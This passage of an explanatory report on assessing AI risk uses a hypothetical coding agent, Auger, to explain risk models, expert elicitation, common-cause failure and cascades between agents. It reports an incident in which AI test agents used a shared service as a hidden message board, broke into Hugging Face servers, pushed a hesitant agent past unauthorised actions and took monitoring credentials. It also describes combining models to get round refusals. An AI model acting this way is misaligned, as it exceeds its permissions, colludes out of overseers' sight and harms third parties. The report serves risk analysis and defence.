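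| Actors | Criminals, up to a group of ten professionals with €1 million; dishonest employees; customers' engineers who make mistakes; the agent itself | Foreign intelligence services, because Pellworth can't judge what Auger would add to their abilities; it will ask a government agency |
| Access | The online interface, the agent, and stolen weights | Published weights, because Pellworth has no plan to publish them |
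| Tools and connected software | Customers' servers, pump and hospital controls, maintenance records, and anything customers linked to Pellworth's previous model | Software that nobody is known to have linked to a similar model; Pellworth will check again every three months |
| People affected | 2,000 interface customers; 200 agent customers; owners of code that others submit; people who depend on the 30 infrastructure customers | Pellworth's rivals and shareholders, because their losses are commercial |
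| Period | One year of sales, and harms that appear within two years of launch | Later harms, because Pellworth can't forecast customers' systems that far ahead |
| Indirect effects | The first response of customers and attackers | Longer chains of effects, until Pellworth has a rule for where to stop |
| Assumptions to confirm | Each agent customer has a live reading for every pump or machine that Auger can restart, and someone on duty who can switch Auger off | None |
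| Reopen the scope if | Auger gets a new tool or a new type of customer, or a serious incident or near miss occurs | Cosmetic changes to the interface, because they don't affect what Auger can do |

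## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm is

Pellworth's scope statement lists the harms to consider, but not how likely or severe they are. To estimate both, the company can build a risk model, a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm with an estimate for each step. Each serious hazard needs its own risk model because, for example, a criminal's attack and a faulty repair have hardly any steps in common.

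A criminal could use Auger to find a flaw in another company's software and break in. Suppose that criminals already make 1,000 such attacks a year with the tools they have, including the best free model, and that 1% succeed, which gives 10 successful attacks. If criminals could use Auger without restriction, Pellworth expects 1,500 attacks a year with a success rate of 1.5%, which gives 22.5. Before safeguards, Auger would therefore add 12.5 successful attacks a year.

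### Splitting the attack into steps

Few people could say whether 1.5% is a reasonable figure. They have a better chance of judging its parts:

| Step | Chance without Auger | Attacks left, of 1,000 | Chance with Auger | Attacks left, of 1,500 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unrepaired flaw | 20% | 200 | 30% | 450 | Pellworth's test of 100 planted flaws |
| Use it to get in | 50% | 100 | 50% | 225 | Published incident reports |
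| Stay undetected for long enough | 25% | 25 | 25% | 56 | Security firms' records |
| Do damage | 40% | 10 | 40% | 22.5 | Insurance claims |

Auger's test score is evidence only about the first step. Auger found 65 flaws where the free model found 40, about 1.6 times as many, but Pellworth raises its estimate of the chance only from 20% to 30% because real code is messier than a test and some owners will repair the flaws in their code first. This estimate is a judgement, and the company should record the reason for it.

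The unchanged figures in the other rows are also judgements, and perhaps optimistic ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that a model's abilities tend to rise together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

The added successes come from more attacks and a higher success rate. At the old rate, 500 more attacks would add 5 successes. The higher rate would add another 5 among the original 1,000 attacks, and the remaining 2.5 come from the two changes together. The split matters when Pellworth chooses safeguards, because limiting how much code each customer can submit would mostly reduce the number of attacks, while warning software owners early would mostly reduce the success rate.

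It is hard to know how finely to split an attack into steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that experts find narrow steps easier to estimate and to match with a test. But a detailed chain of steps leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate, and two experts may picture different routes when they judge the same step. The paper suggests splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it, and leaving out steps that an attacker could skip.

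Unnecessary steps also make a risk look smaller than it is. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the overall chance is only 11%, so anyone who wants a low estimate can get one by adding steps.

### Event trees and fault trees

The table follows one path through an event tree. An event tree starts with an initiating event, here an attack, and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The full tree would also include failed attacks, since a company that catches an intruder still has to pay for the clean-up. It would then divide successful attacks into those that harm one company and those that spread to many.

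A fault tree starts with the harm, such as a town losing its water, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If the town loses water only when both of its pumps are off, and each pump is off on 1 day in 100, the chance on any given day is 1 in 10,000. This assumes the pumps fail independently. If a shared weakness lets one cause shut off both pumps (a common-cause failure), the real chance could be far higher.

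If either of two causes is enough, the calculation is different. An attacker who has a 10% chance of getting in with a fake email and a 20% chance of getting in through a flaw, and who tries both, succeeds with a probability of:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

Assessors can easily miss alternative routes to the same harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who wants a dangerous virus could make it, take it from a collection or find it in nature. A risk model that includes only one of these routes underestimates the chance of success.

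Nuclear engineers first used both kinds of tree on a large scale in a 1975 US reactor safety study. Jackson and colleagues caution that these methods assume people can identify most failures in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a reactor.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying down the table is correct only if each percentage refers to attacks that have passed all the earlier steps. Using averages over all attacks instead can cause a large error.

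For example, suppose that 20% of companies have weak security and 80% have strong security. Attackers can get into 40% of the weak companies and 5% of the strong ones. They could stay undetected in 50% of the weak companies and 5% of the strong ones. Across all companies, the average chance of getting in is 12% and the average chance of staying undetected is 14%, and multiplying these gives 1.7%. But the correct answer is 4.2%:

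(0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.042

The averages are misleading because attackers mostly get into companies with weak defenses, where they are also more likely to stay undetected.

A Bayesian network represents such links in a diagram. Each uncertain thing is a point, arrows run from causes to effects, and each point has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. In this example, arrows would run from "security" to both "gets in" and "stays undetected". An assessor can also use the network to reason backwards from effects to causes. If Pellworth learned that an attacker had got into a company, the probability that the company's security was weak would rise from 20% to 67%. An assessor can revise other estimates in the same way when a new test result or incident report arrives.

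*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using Bayesian networks to identify which abilities and circumstances are most likely to push a risk past an intolerable level. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't easily show how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Its probability tables also grow quickly, and a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

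### Asking experts

Nobody has data on how often criminals succeed with Auger, because no criminal has used it. Pellworth will have to rely partly on informed guesses, and how it collects them will affect their accuracy. If it asks for them in a meeting, junior staff may defer to the chief engineer, and the first number anyone mentions may influence all the others.

Structured expert judgement is a set of procedures for avoiding such problems. In the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-20th century, experts give estimates separately, see anonymous feedback on the others' answers, and then revise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) recounts that researchers later added ways to give more weight to experts who perform better, as usually measured by questions with known answers.

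Murray, Barrett and colleagues use a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first estimate alone, then discuss their reasons as a group and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. An expert might say that attackers with Auger would find an unrepaired flaw 30% of the time, with a range from 22% to 45% and 80% confidence. Asking for the confidence separately helps counter people's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

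Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), and nine took part in estimating the risk from one ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand payment. Each had to make up to 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Some experts sensibly gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, but others hardly did. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

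The researchers also asked a language model to play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. A developer who replaced the human panel with a language model could therefore get a much lower estimate of the risk without intending to.

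Expert forecasts can sometimes be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that practised general forecasters predicted the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. One trial can't show that this holds everywhere, but it is a good reason for Pellworth to include a few such forecasters on its panel along with security engineers. After participants saw the results and each other's answers, their forecasts of a large outbreak also moved closer together. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because people who read the same study can all be wrong in the same way.

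The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers document how their past risk estimates compare with the actual effects of similar models. If Pellworth predicted 20 cases of misuse of its previous model and found two, it should ask why before trusting the same people's estimates for Auger.

### The added loss

Without safeguards, Auger would add 12.5 successful attacks a year. Pellworth estimates that its identity checks, refusals and monitoring would block 60% of these, leaving 5. When comparing kinds of access, it assumed that nine in ten would-be attackers would be blocked. The estimate here is more cautious because attackers who get past the checks are likely to be the more skilled ones, and some will use stolen accounts.

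An ordinary success costs its victims $4 million. Pellworth's engineers think that about 1% of successes would cascade, meaning that the damage spreads to other organisations, and that each of these would cost $1 billion. The average cost of a success is then:

(0.99 × $4 million) + (0.01 × $1 billion) = $13.96 million

Five additional successful attacks a year, at an average loss of $14 million each, give an expected added loss of about $70 million a year. Without safeguards, the added loss would be about $175 million a year. The 10 attacks a year that succeed without Auger already cost about $140 million, which isn't part of the loss Auger adds.

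The expected loss of $70 million a year is an average over many years, and no single year's loss would be close to it. With 5 added successes a year and a 1% chance of each one cascading, a cascade would happen about once in 20 years. The added loss would be about $20 million in a typical year and more than $1 billion in a year with a cascade. Pellworth should report the roughly 5% yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss alongside the average, because a company or town that could absorb $70 million every year might not survive losing $1 billion in one year.

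None of the inputs is certain, so Pellworth should also change them one at a time and see what happens to the $70 million:

| Input | Plausible values | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year with Auger | 1,300 to 1,800 | $53 million to $95 million |
| Success rate with Auger | 1.2% to 2% | $45 million to $112 million |
| Added successes blocked by safeguards | 80% to 40% | $35 million to $105 million |
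| Cost of an ordinary success | $2 million to $8 million | $60 million to $90 million |
| Cost of a cascading success | $0.5 billion to $2 billion | $45 million to $120 million |
| Share of successes that cascade | 0.1% to 5% | $25 million to $269 million |

The share of successes that would cascade affects the result most, because it is the least certain number and applies to the most expensive outcome. The engineers can't say whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. Moving between those two values changes the result more than tenfold, and raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss from about 0.5% to 22%. If a cascade cost only $5 million, this uncertainty would hardly matter.

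Pellworth's engineers would do better to spend another month finding out which customers depend on each other than measuring how many flaws Auger can find. A map of those dependencies can narrow the cascading share. The engineers already have the test for finding flaws, but even a perfect measurement would hardly narrow the range.

Changing one input at a time understates the full uncertainty. The added loss would be about $3 million a year if every input took its most favourable value in the table, and about $1.7 billion if every input took its worst. Both extremes are unlikely, so a Monte Carlo simulation gives a more useful range. It picks a value for each input at random, weighted by how plausible it is, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Pellworth could then report the range that contains 90% of the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues draw all the values in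 each round from the same expert, so that a pessimist's answers don't cancel out an optimist's.

The estimate leaves out the large effect of defenders using Auger too. If repairs made with Auger prevented 5 of the 10 attacks that succeed today, and those attacks would have cost the average amount, the net added loss would be zero. Pellworth should estimate this benefit separately and show both figures, since the repairs may not benefit the same people the new attacks harm.

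### Published estimates of AI risk

Researchers have begun to build risk models like Pellworth's for real AI systems. In a workshop described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), organisers asked experts to translate scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, into a probability for one step of an attack. The organisers call the workshop a preliminary demonstration.

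Murray, Quarks and colleagues assessed nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's fake invoice to a government's espionage. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They split the attacks using a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics and took baseline figures from a period before criminals used AI much. They then estimated what would change as AI models solved harder tasks on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

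In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. None of the four quantities was consistently the main reason for the increase. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently got more help from AI.

AI appeared to reduce the loss in two scenarios, espionage by a government and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because of how the loss was estimated. In both, the estimates came from the language model and not from human experts. The model predicted that current AI would sometimes hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But it also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, leaving out some of the rare, very expensive outcomes, which lowered the average.

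Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their work assumes that attackers get full use of the AI and that defenders don't improve. It is also becoming dated. Anterola and colleagues report that AI models could solve about 93% of Cybench by July 2026, so the future that Murray, Quarks and colleagues treated as hypothetical has nearly arrived on that benchmark.

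Anterola and colleagues make the bolder estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage worldwide. Their baseline for that damage is $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Much as Pellworth does, they multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success for ten kinds of attack.

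About 73% of that sum comes from common crimes such as fake emails, where defenders also use AI. The estimate doesn't account for this defensive use. If defenders' AI prevented half of the added harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. Both totals are far above the authors' reference point of $1 billion, and the added harm would also stay far above it with the lowest baseline. However, all of these results depend on figures for how much AI helps attackers, which the authors chose themselves.

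Biological harm is harder to estimate because there have been so few attacks. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helped them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

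In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

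Both biology estimates show the risk rising by a factor of roughly five to seven. But they concern different events and depend heavily on expert opinion, so their agreement is only modest support. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their own method to biology and concluded that there was too little evidence for a defensible number.

### False precision

A critic could fairly say that Pellworth's $70 million is several guesses multiplied together, and the calculation makes them seem more authoritative than they did separately. A manager who reads "$70 million" in a summary may never see the range. An engineer who wants a smaller figure can cut it to $45 million by changing the cascading share from 1% to 0.5%, and no one could prove the new figure wrong.

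Many experts at the workshop doubted that more complicated risk models were worthwhile with such poor data, because extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The results are also hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues add that a model that covers only some possible scenarios is likely to underestimate the total risk.

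The usual reply is that a decision made without numbers relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Releasing Auger on the basis of its test score alone would do this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that a vague prediction is hard to prove wrong. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" would fit almost any outcome, whereas anyone can check a forecast of a tenfold rise against what happens. Written numbers also help people find the source of a disagreement. Two engineers who argue about whether Auger is safe may discover that they agree on everything except the cascading share.

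The model's inputs are still guesses, so Pellworth can trust it more for comparing options than for estimating the size of the loss. For example, improving the safeguards so that they block 80% of added successes would halve the added loss, whether the cascading share is 0.1% or 5%. Halving the cascading share would always save less. The company can therefore rank these two measures without knowing the true share, and then compare their costs. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest building several risk models with different assumptions, because the same measure may work best in all of them even when their estimates of the expected damage differ.

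Using the model to show that Auger falls below a fixed limit is much harder to justify, because the range may well include the limit. (The acceptable level of risk is a matter for the release decision.) In either case, whenever Pellworth quotes the $70 million, it should also give the range of $25 million to $269 million and the reason for that range.

### When a rating in words is better

Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards allow assessors to express risk in words, numbers or something between the two, depending on context and purpose. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends considering both words and numbers where possible.

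Words are better than numbers for estimating a risk that has no baseline. Murray, Quarks and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. This doesn't happen today, so the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of help from AI still gives zero. An assessor can say that such an attack would be very severe and has become more plausible, and explain why, but would have little evidence for a precise percentage. The same is true of a model escaping its developer's control in a way that no earlier model has.

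A rating is also sensible for a first pass through a long list. Pellworth can't build a full risk model for every combination of hazard, attacker and victim in its scope, but it can rate them all in a few days and save the detailed work for the worst. Some harms also have no natural unit. The failure of a payment system can be measured in dollars, but a dollar figure poorly describes what a patient loses when their psychiatric records appear online. And working out a more exact number is a waste of time if every plausible number would lead to the same decision.

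Ratings need definitions, because one manager may use "unlikely" for a 1 in 10 chance and another for 1 in 1,000. Ratings also can't be added up, so a table of them would not show whether ten hazards rated "low" are together more dangerous than one rated "high".

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe it, the approach uses broad bands that cover whole orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities. The assessor estimates the chance that an ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows, then combines the likelihood with the severity on a ten-level scale.

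Bands would suit Pellworth's cascading share. The engineers can't justify choosing 1% over 2%, but they may be able to defend "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20" and explain what would raise or lower it. They shouldn't replace a number with words just because the number would be embarrassing. If they believe that more than 1 success in 100 would cascade, writing "low" in the assessment would hide the most important thing they know.

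## Risks that compound across connected systems

If Pellworth tests only Auger, it can't find out how often a successful attack would spread to other organisations. That depends on which services Auger shares with other systems, which other models its users have, which agents it exchanges messages with, and how many customers rely on it at once.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. The paper gives the example of power grids, where the line most likely to bring down the network isn't necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. Similarly, an assessor who ranked Auger's customers by size could overlook a small one that many others depend on.

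### Checks that fail together

Suppose each repair goes through three checks before Pellworth's agent installs it: automatic tests, a code review by a second copy of Auger, and a trial run on a simulation of the customer's equipment. Each check misses 1% of faulty repairs. If the checks fail independently, only one faulty repair in a million gets past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

However, all three might rely on the same description of the customer's equipment. If that description is out of date, a repair that would stop the real pump could pass every check. Suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a shared cause like this, which defeats all three at once. If q is the failure rate of each check and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is roughly:

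βq + ((1 − β)q)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001

A faulty repair would then get through about once in a thousand times, a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggested. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps:

| Number of checks | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
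|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers call β the beta factor. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default way to model common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protective barriers that differ in what they measure, their technology, or their power source. Pellworth could apply this by having one check read the pump's settings directly, without using the description.

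AI systems may share more than a tenth of their failures. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers wrote the same program without communicating, and their versions failed together significantly more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The agents used 23 models to write 48 versions, which also had substantial failures in common.

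AI reviewers have the same weakness. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent judgement as two independent judges would. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, at least 44% of each judge's mistakes would have a shared cause. If β were 0.44, Pellworth's three checks would all fail together about once in 230 times. The comparison is rough, because judges that have nothing in common can still make the same mistake on a hard question.

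Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of one model bet on the answers to questions. Together, the copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 copies made almost no difference. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. These were small models answering questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to Auger. Even so, Pellworth would do better to replace the reviewing copy of Auger with a different company's model than to add nine more copies.

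### Models that complete each other's work

A model that refuses harmful requests can still help an attacker who has a second model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated this with models now long out of date. Each of its 300 tasks called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused. Llama 2 70B, a free model, usually complied but wrote poor code. Neither model alone succeeded on more than about 3% of the tasks, but together they succeeded on 43%.

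The leading model did only the difficult, harmless part of each task, and the free model did the easy, harmful part. The leading model's refusals offered no protection, because nobody asked it for anything harmful.

The 43% result was the most dramatic. Another free model already succeeded 24% of the time alone and reached 50% with Claude's help, while a weaker one reached only 4%. GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact rates are uncertain. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that pairing a less restricted model with a leading one often increased harmful capability, though the increase was generally smaller when the less restricted model was already strong.

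Pellworth should calculate Auger's marginal risk by measuring how much it adds to what an attacker can do with other models. Suppose the best free model completes 10 of 100 attack tasks by itself, and Auger, with its refusals switched on, completes 2. If an attacker who uses both can complete 30, Auger adds 20, which Pellworth could miss if it compared only the models' separate scores.

Pellworth can't test every combination. With 20 other models, there are 20 ways to combine Auger with one of them and 190 ways to combine it with two. Pellworth could start with the strongest free models, since an attacker probably would too. It would also have to repeat the test when a better free model came out, even if Auger hadn't changed. Jones and colleagues recommend this kind of testing for as long as a model is in use.

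### Errors and instructions that spread between agents

When agents work in a chain, each one may treat the previous agent's output as fact. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions using the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost an average of about 6% of the remaining correct answers, a loss that someone checking a single rewrite might have accepted. A current model would probably lose less each time, but even at 1% per rewrite, accuracy would fall as far after about 47 rewrites.

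How an error spreads between agents also depends on how they are connected. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured how many other agents adopted it. In a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. An agent that received the error from several others at once was more likely to adopt it, because the repeated mentions reinforced each other.

Agents can also correct the errors they receive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that testing only the final answer doesn't show which agents amplify errors and which remove them. They measured how each agent responded to errors and used these measurements to predict how errors would spread through the whole system. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Pellworth could use similar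 measurements to decide where to put a check.

False instructions can do more damage than false facts because agents act on them. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through up to a million agents. The number of steps grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, so doubling the network added only a fixed number of steps.

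An assessor can estimate the size of a cascade from the average number of further failures that each failure triggers, which we can call r. The original failure triggers r more, these trigger r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 20 when r is 0.95. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until someone stops it or no systems are left to fail.

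Suppose Pellworth finds that an outage at one agent customer would cause an average of 0.5 outages at others. Each initial outage would then lead to an average of two outages in total, including itself. Now suppose Pellworth adds a feature that lets agents at different customers warn each other about flaws and act on the warnings without checking them. If this raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9, the total rises from two to ten. Auger's test score would not reflect the change. Removing the feature would reduce the total as much as preventing four out of five initial outages.

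The average can be misleading when r is close to 1. If further failures happen at random, about 41% of initial failures trigger no others when r is 0.9, even though the average total is ten. A company that had seen three small incidents might wrongly conclude that its failures don't spread.

The formula also assumes that r stays the same throughout the cascade. In practice, r may fall because some of the next systems have already failed, or rise because engineers are too busy to help everyone.

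### One fault, many users

A fault in a widely used model can harm many customers even if they are unconnected. Suppose each of Pellworth's 200 agent customers has a 1 in 200 chance each year of an outage from a faulty repair, and Pellworth's engineers can restore ten customers a day. If the faults are separate, Pellworth can expect about one outage a year, lasting a day.

If the outages all come from one faulty update, the expected number is still one a year, but there is now a 1 in 200 chance each year of 200 outages at once. The last customers would wait 20 days for help, and the outages would add up to 2,100 customer-days. The expected loss therefore rises from 1 customer-day a year to 10.5, although no customer is more likely to have an outage.

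Pellworth could avoid most of this by sending each update to ten customers first. If the fault appeared within a day, the total would be about 10 customer-days instead of 2,100. This wouldn't help with a fault that stays hidden for months, so Pellworth also needs a quick way to reverse an update.

Using agents from several companies may give customers only limited protection, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

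Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. About 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if the employers chose at random, but around 20% got none when each employer used a randomly chosen AI model. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because every employer was filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuited to it.

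*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) adds that any measure of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions they include. For example, if one wrong answer is especially tempting, even unrelated models will choose it more than a third of the time. This makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from how developers build their models. Shared mistakes are a problem for a customer who wants a backup for Auger, whatever their cause, so the customer should test both agents on the same problems before relying on one to catch the other's errors.

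### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in separate test runs at OpenAI began working together and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, during training, one agent left a note there about a missing file, and others found it. Agents then began using the service as a message board and found a way to reach the internet through it. The service was still available in the cybersecurity tests that followed.

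OpenAI gives a detailed timeline in its technical report. Staff saw several warning signs before the company stopped the tests:

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test and the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
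| 4 and 5 July | The agents' heavy use put the shared service out of action | Staff rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents set up a new message board on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they also got into the environment of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal and an account at another service.

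Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use a freely available model instead. Safeguards that make one model harder to misuse can therefore slow the defence against attacks that use another.

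*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing the agents individually would have underestimated what they could do together.

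The agents also passed instructions to each other. One stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but they accepted free use of its models. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Their account is strong evidence of the scale of the collaboration, but less reliable evidence of why particular agents behaved as they did.

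The events behind the incident were not independent, although OpenAI calls it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks had a reason to look for help, and the shared service gave them a way to find each other. Multiplying separate probabilities for these events would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk.

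OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack. Staff also need to act on alerts, and in June they let the test continue.

OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal, but independence may be hard to achieve. In a separate intrusion on 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An attacker who has already got past other controls could use such credentials to interfere with monitoring, so that both safeguards fail together.

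### Questions to ask about connections

The pre-test checklist covers the isolation of a single test. For the wider system, an assessor should ask the developer these questions and request evidence for each answer:

1. What do the safeguards have in common? They may share a model, a password, a supplier or a source of information. Pellworth should find out what would happen if each shared item failed, starting with the description of the customer's equipment.

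2. What can users do with this model and the other models they already have? The developer should test it with at least the strongest free model and name the date or event that will trigger a new test.

3. Which services can supposedly separate copies of the model both write to? A diagram of the intended connections isn't enough, since OpenAI's package service wasn't meant to carry messages. One copy could try to leave a harmless note for another, while engineers check whether it arrives.

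4. Whose instructions will an agent follow? Pellworth's agent should treat a message from another customer's agent as information to check, even if it claims to carry someone's approval.

5. If one system fails, how many others fail with it? The developer should give a range for r and explain what could raise it. If the range includes 1, the assessor shouldn't accept an average loss as a summary of the risk.

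6. How many customers receive the same update at once, and how long would it take to reverse it? The answer should include the time needed to restore customers whose systems have already stopped.

7. Who hears about an early warning, and who can stop the work? If a junior engineer at Pellworth saw two copies of Auger exchanging messages, that engineer should be able to stop both and leave the decision to restart them to someone else.

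8. Has anyone tested the connected system as a whole? If the developer has tested only its parts, the assessor should treat the estimate of compounding risk as a judgement and ask for a larger margin of safety.

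## Tracing effects on critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and communications. Pellworth expects 30 of its 200 agent customers to run such systems. Damage at one of these customers could spread through connections Pellworth can't see.

### Four routes to infrastructure

An AI model can affect infrastructure in four ways. A criminal can use it to attack an operator. An operator can build it into its own systems, as when Pellworth's agent repairs a pump's controller. Many operators can rely on the same model as a service, so a single outage affects them all at once. The data centres that train and run models use so much electricity that a sudden change in their demand can disturb the power grid.

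Pellworth has only part of the information it needs about each route:

| Route | What Pellworth can know | What only others know |
|---|---|---|
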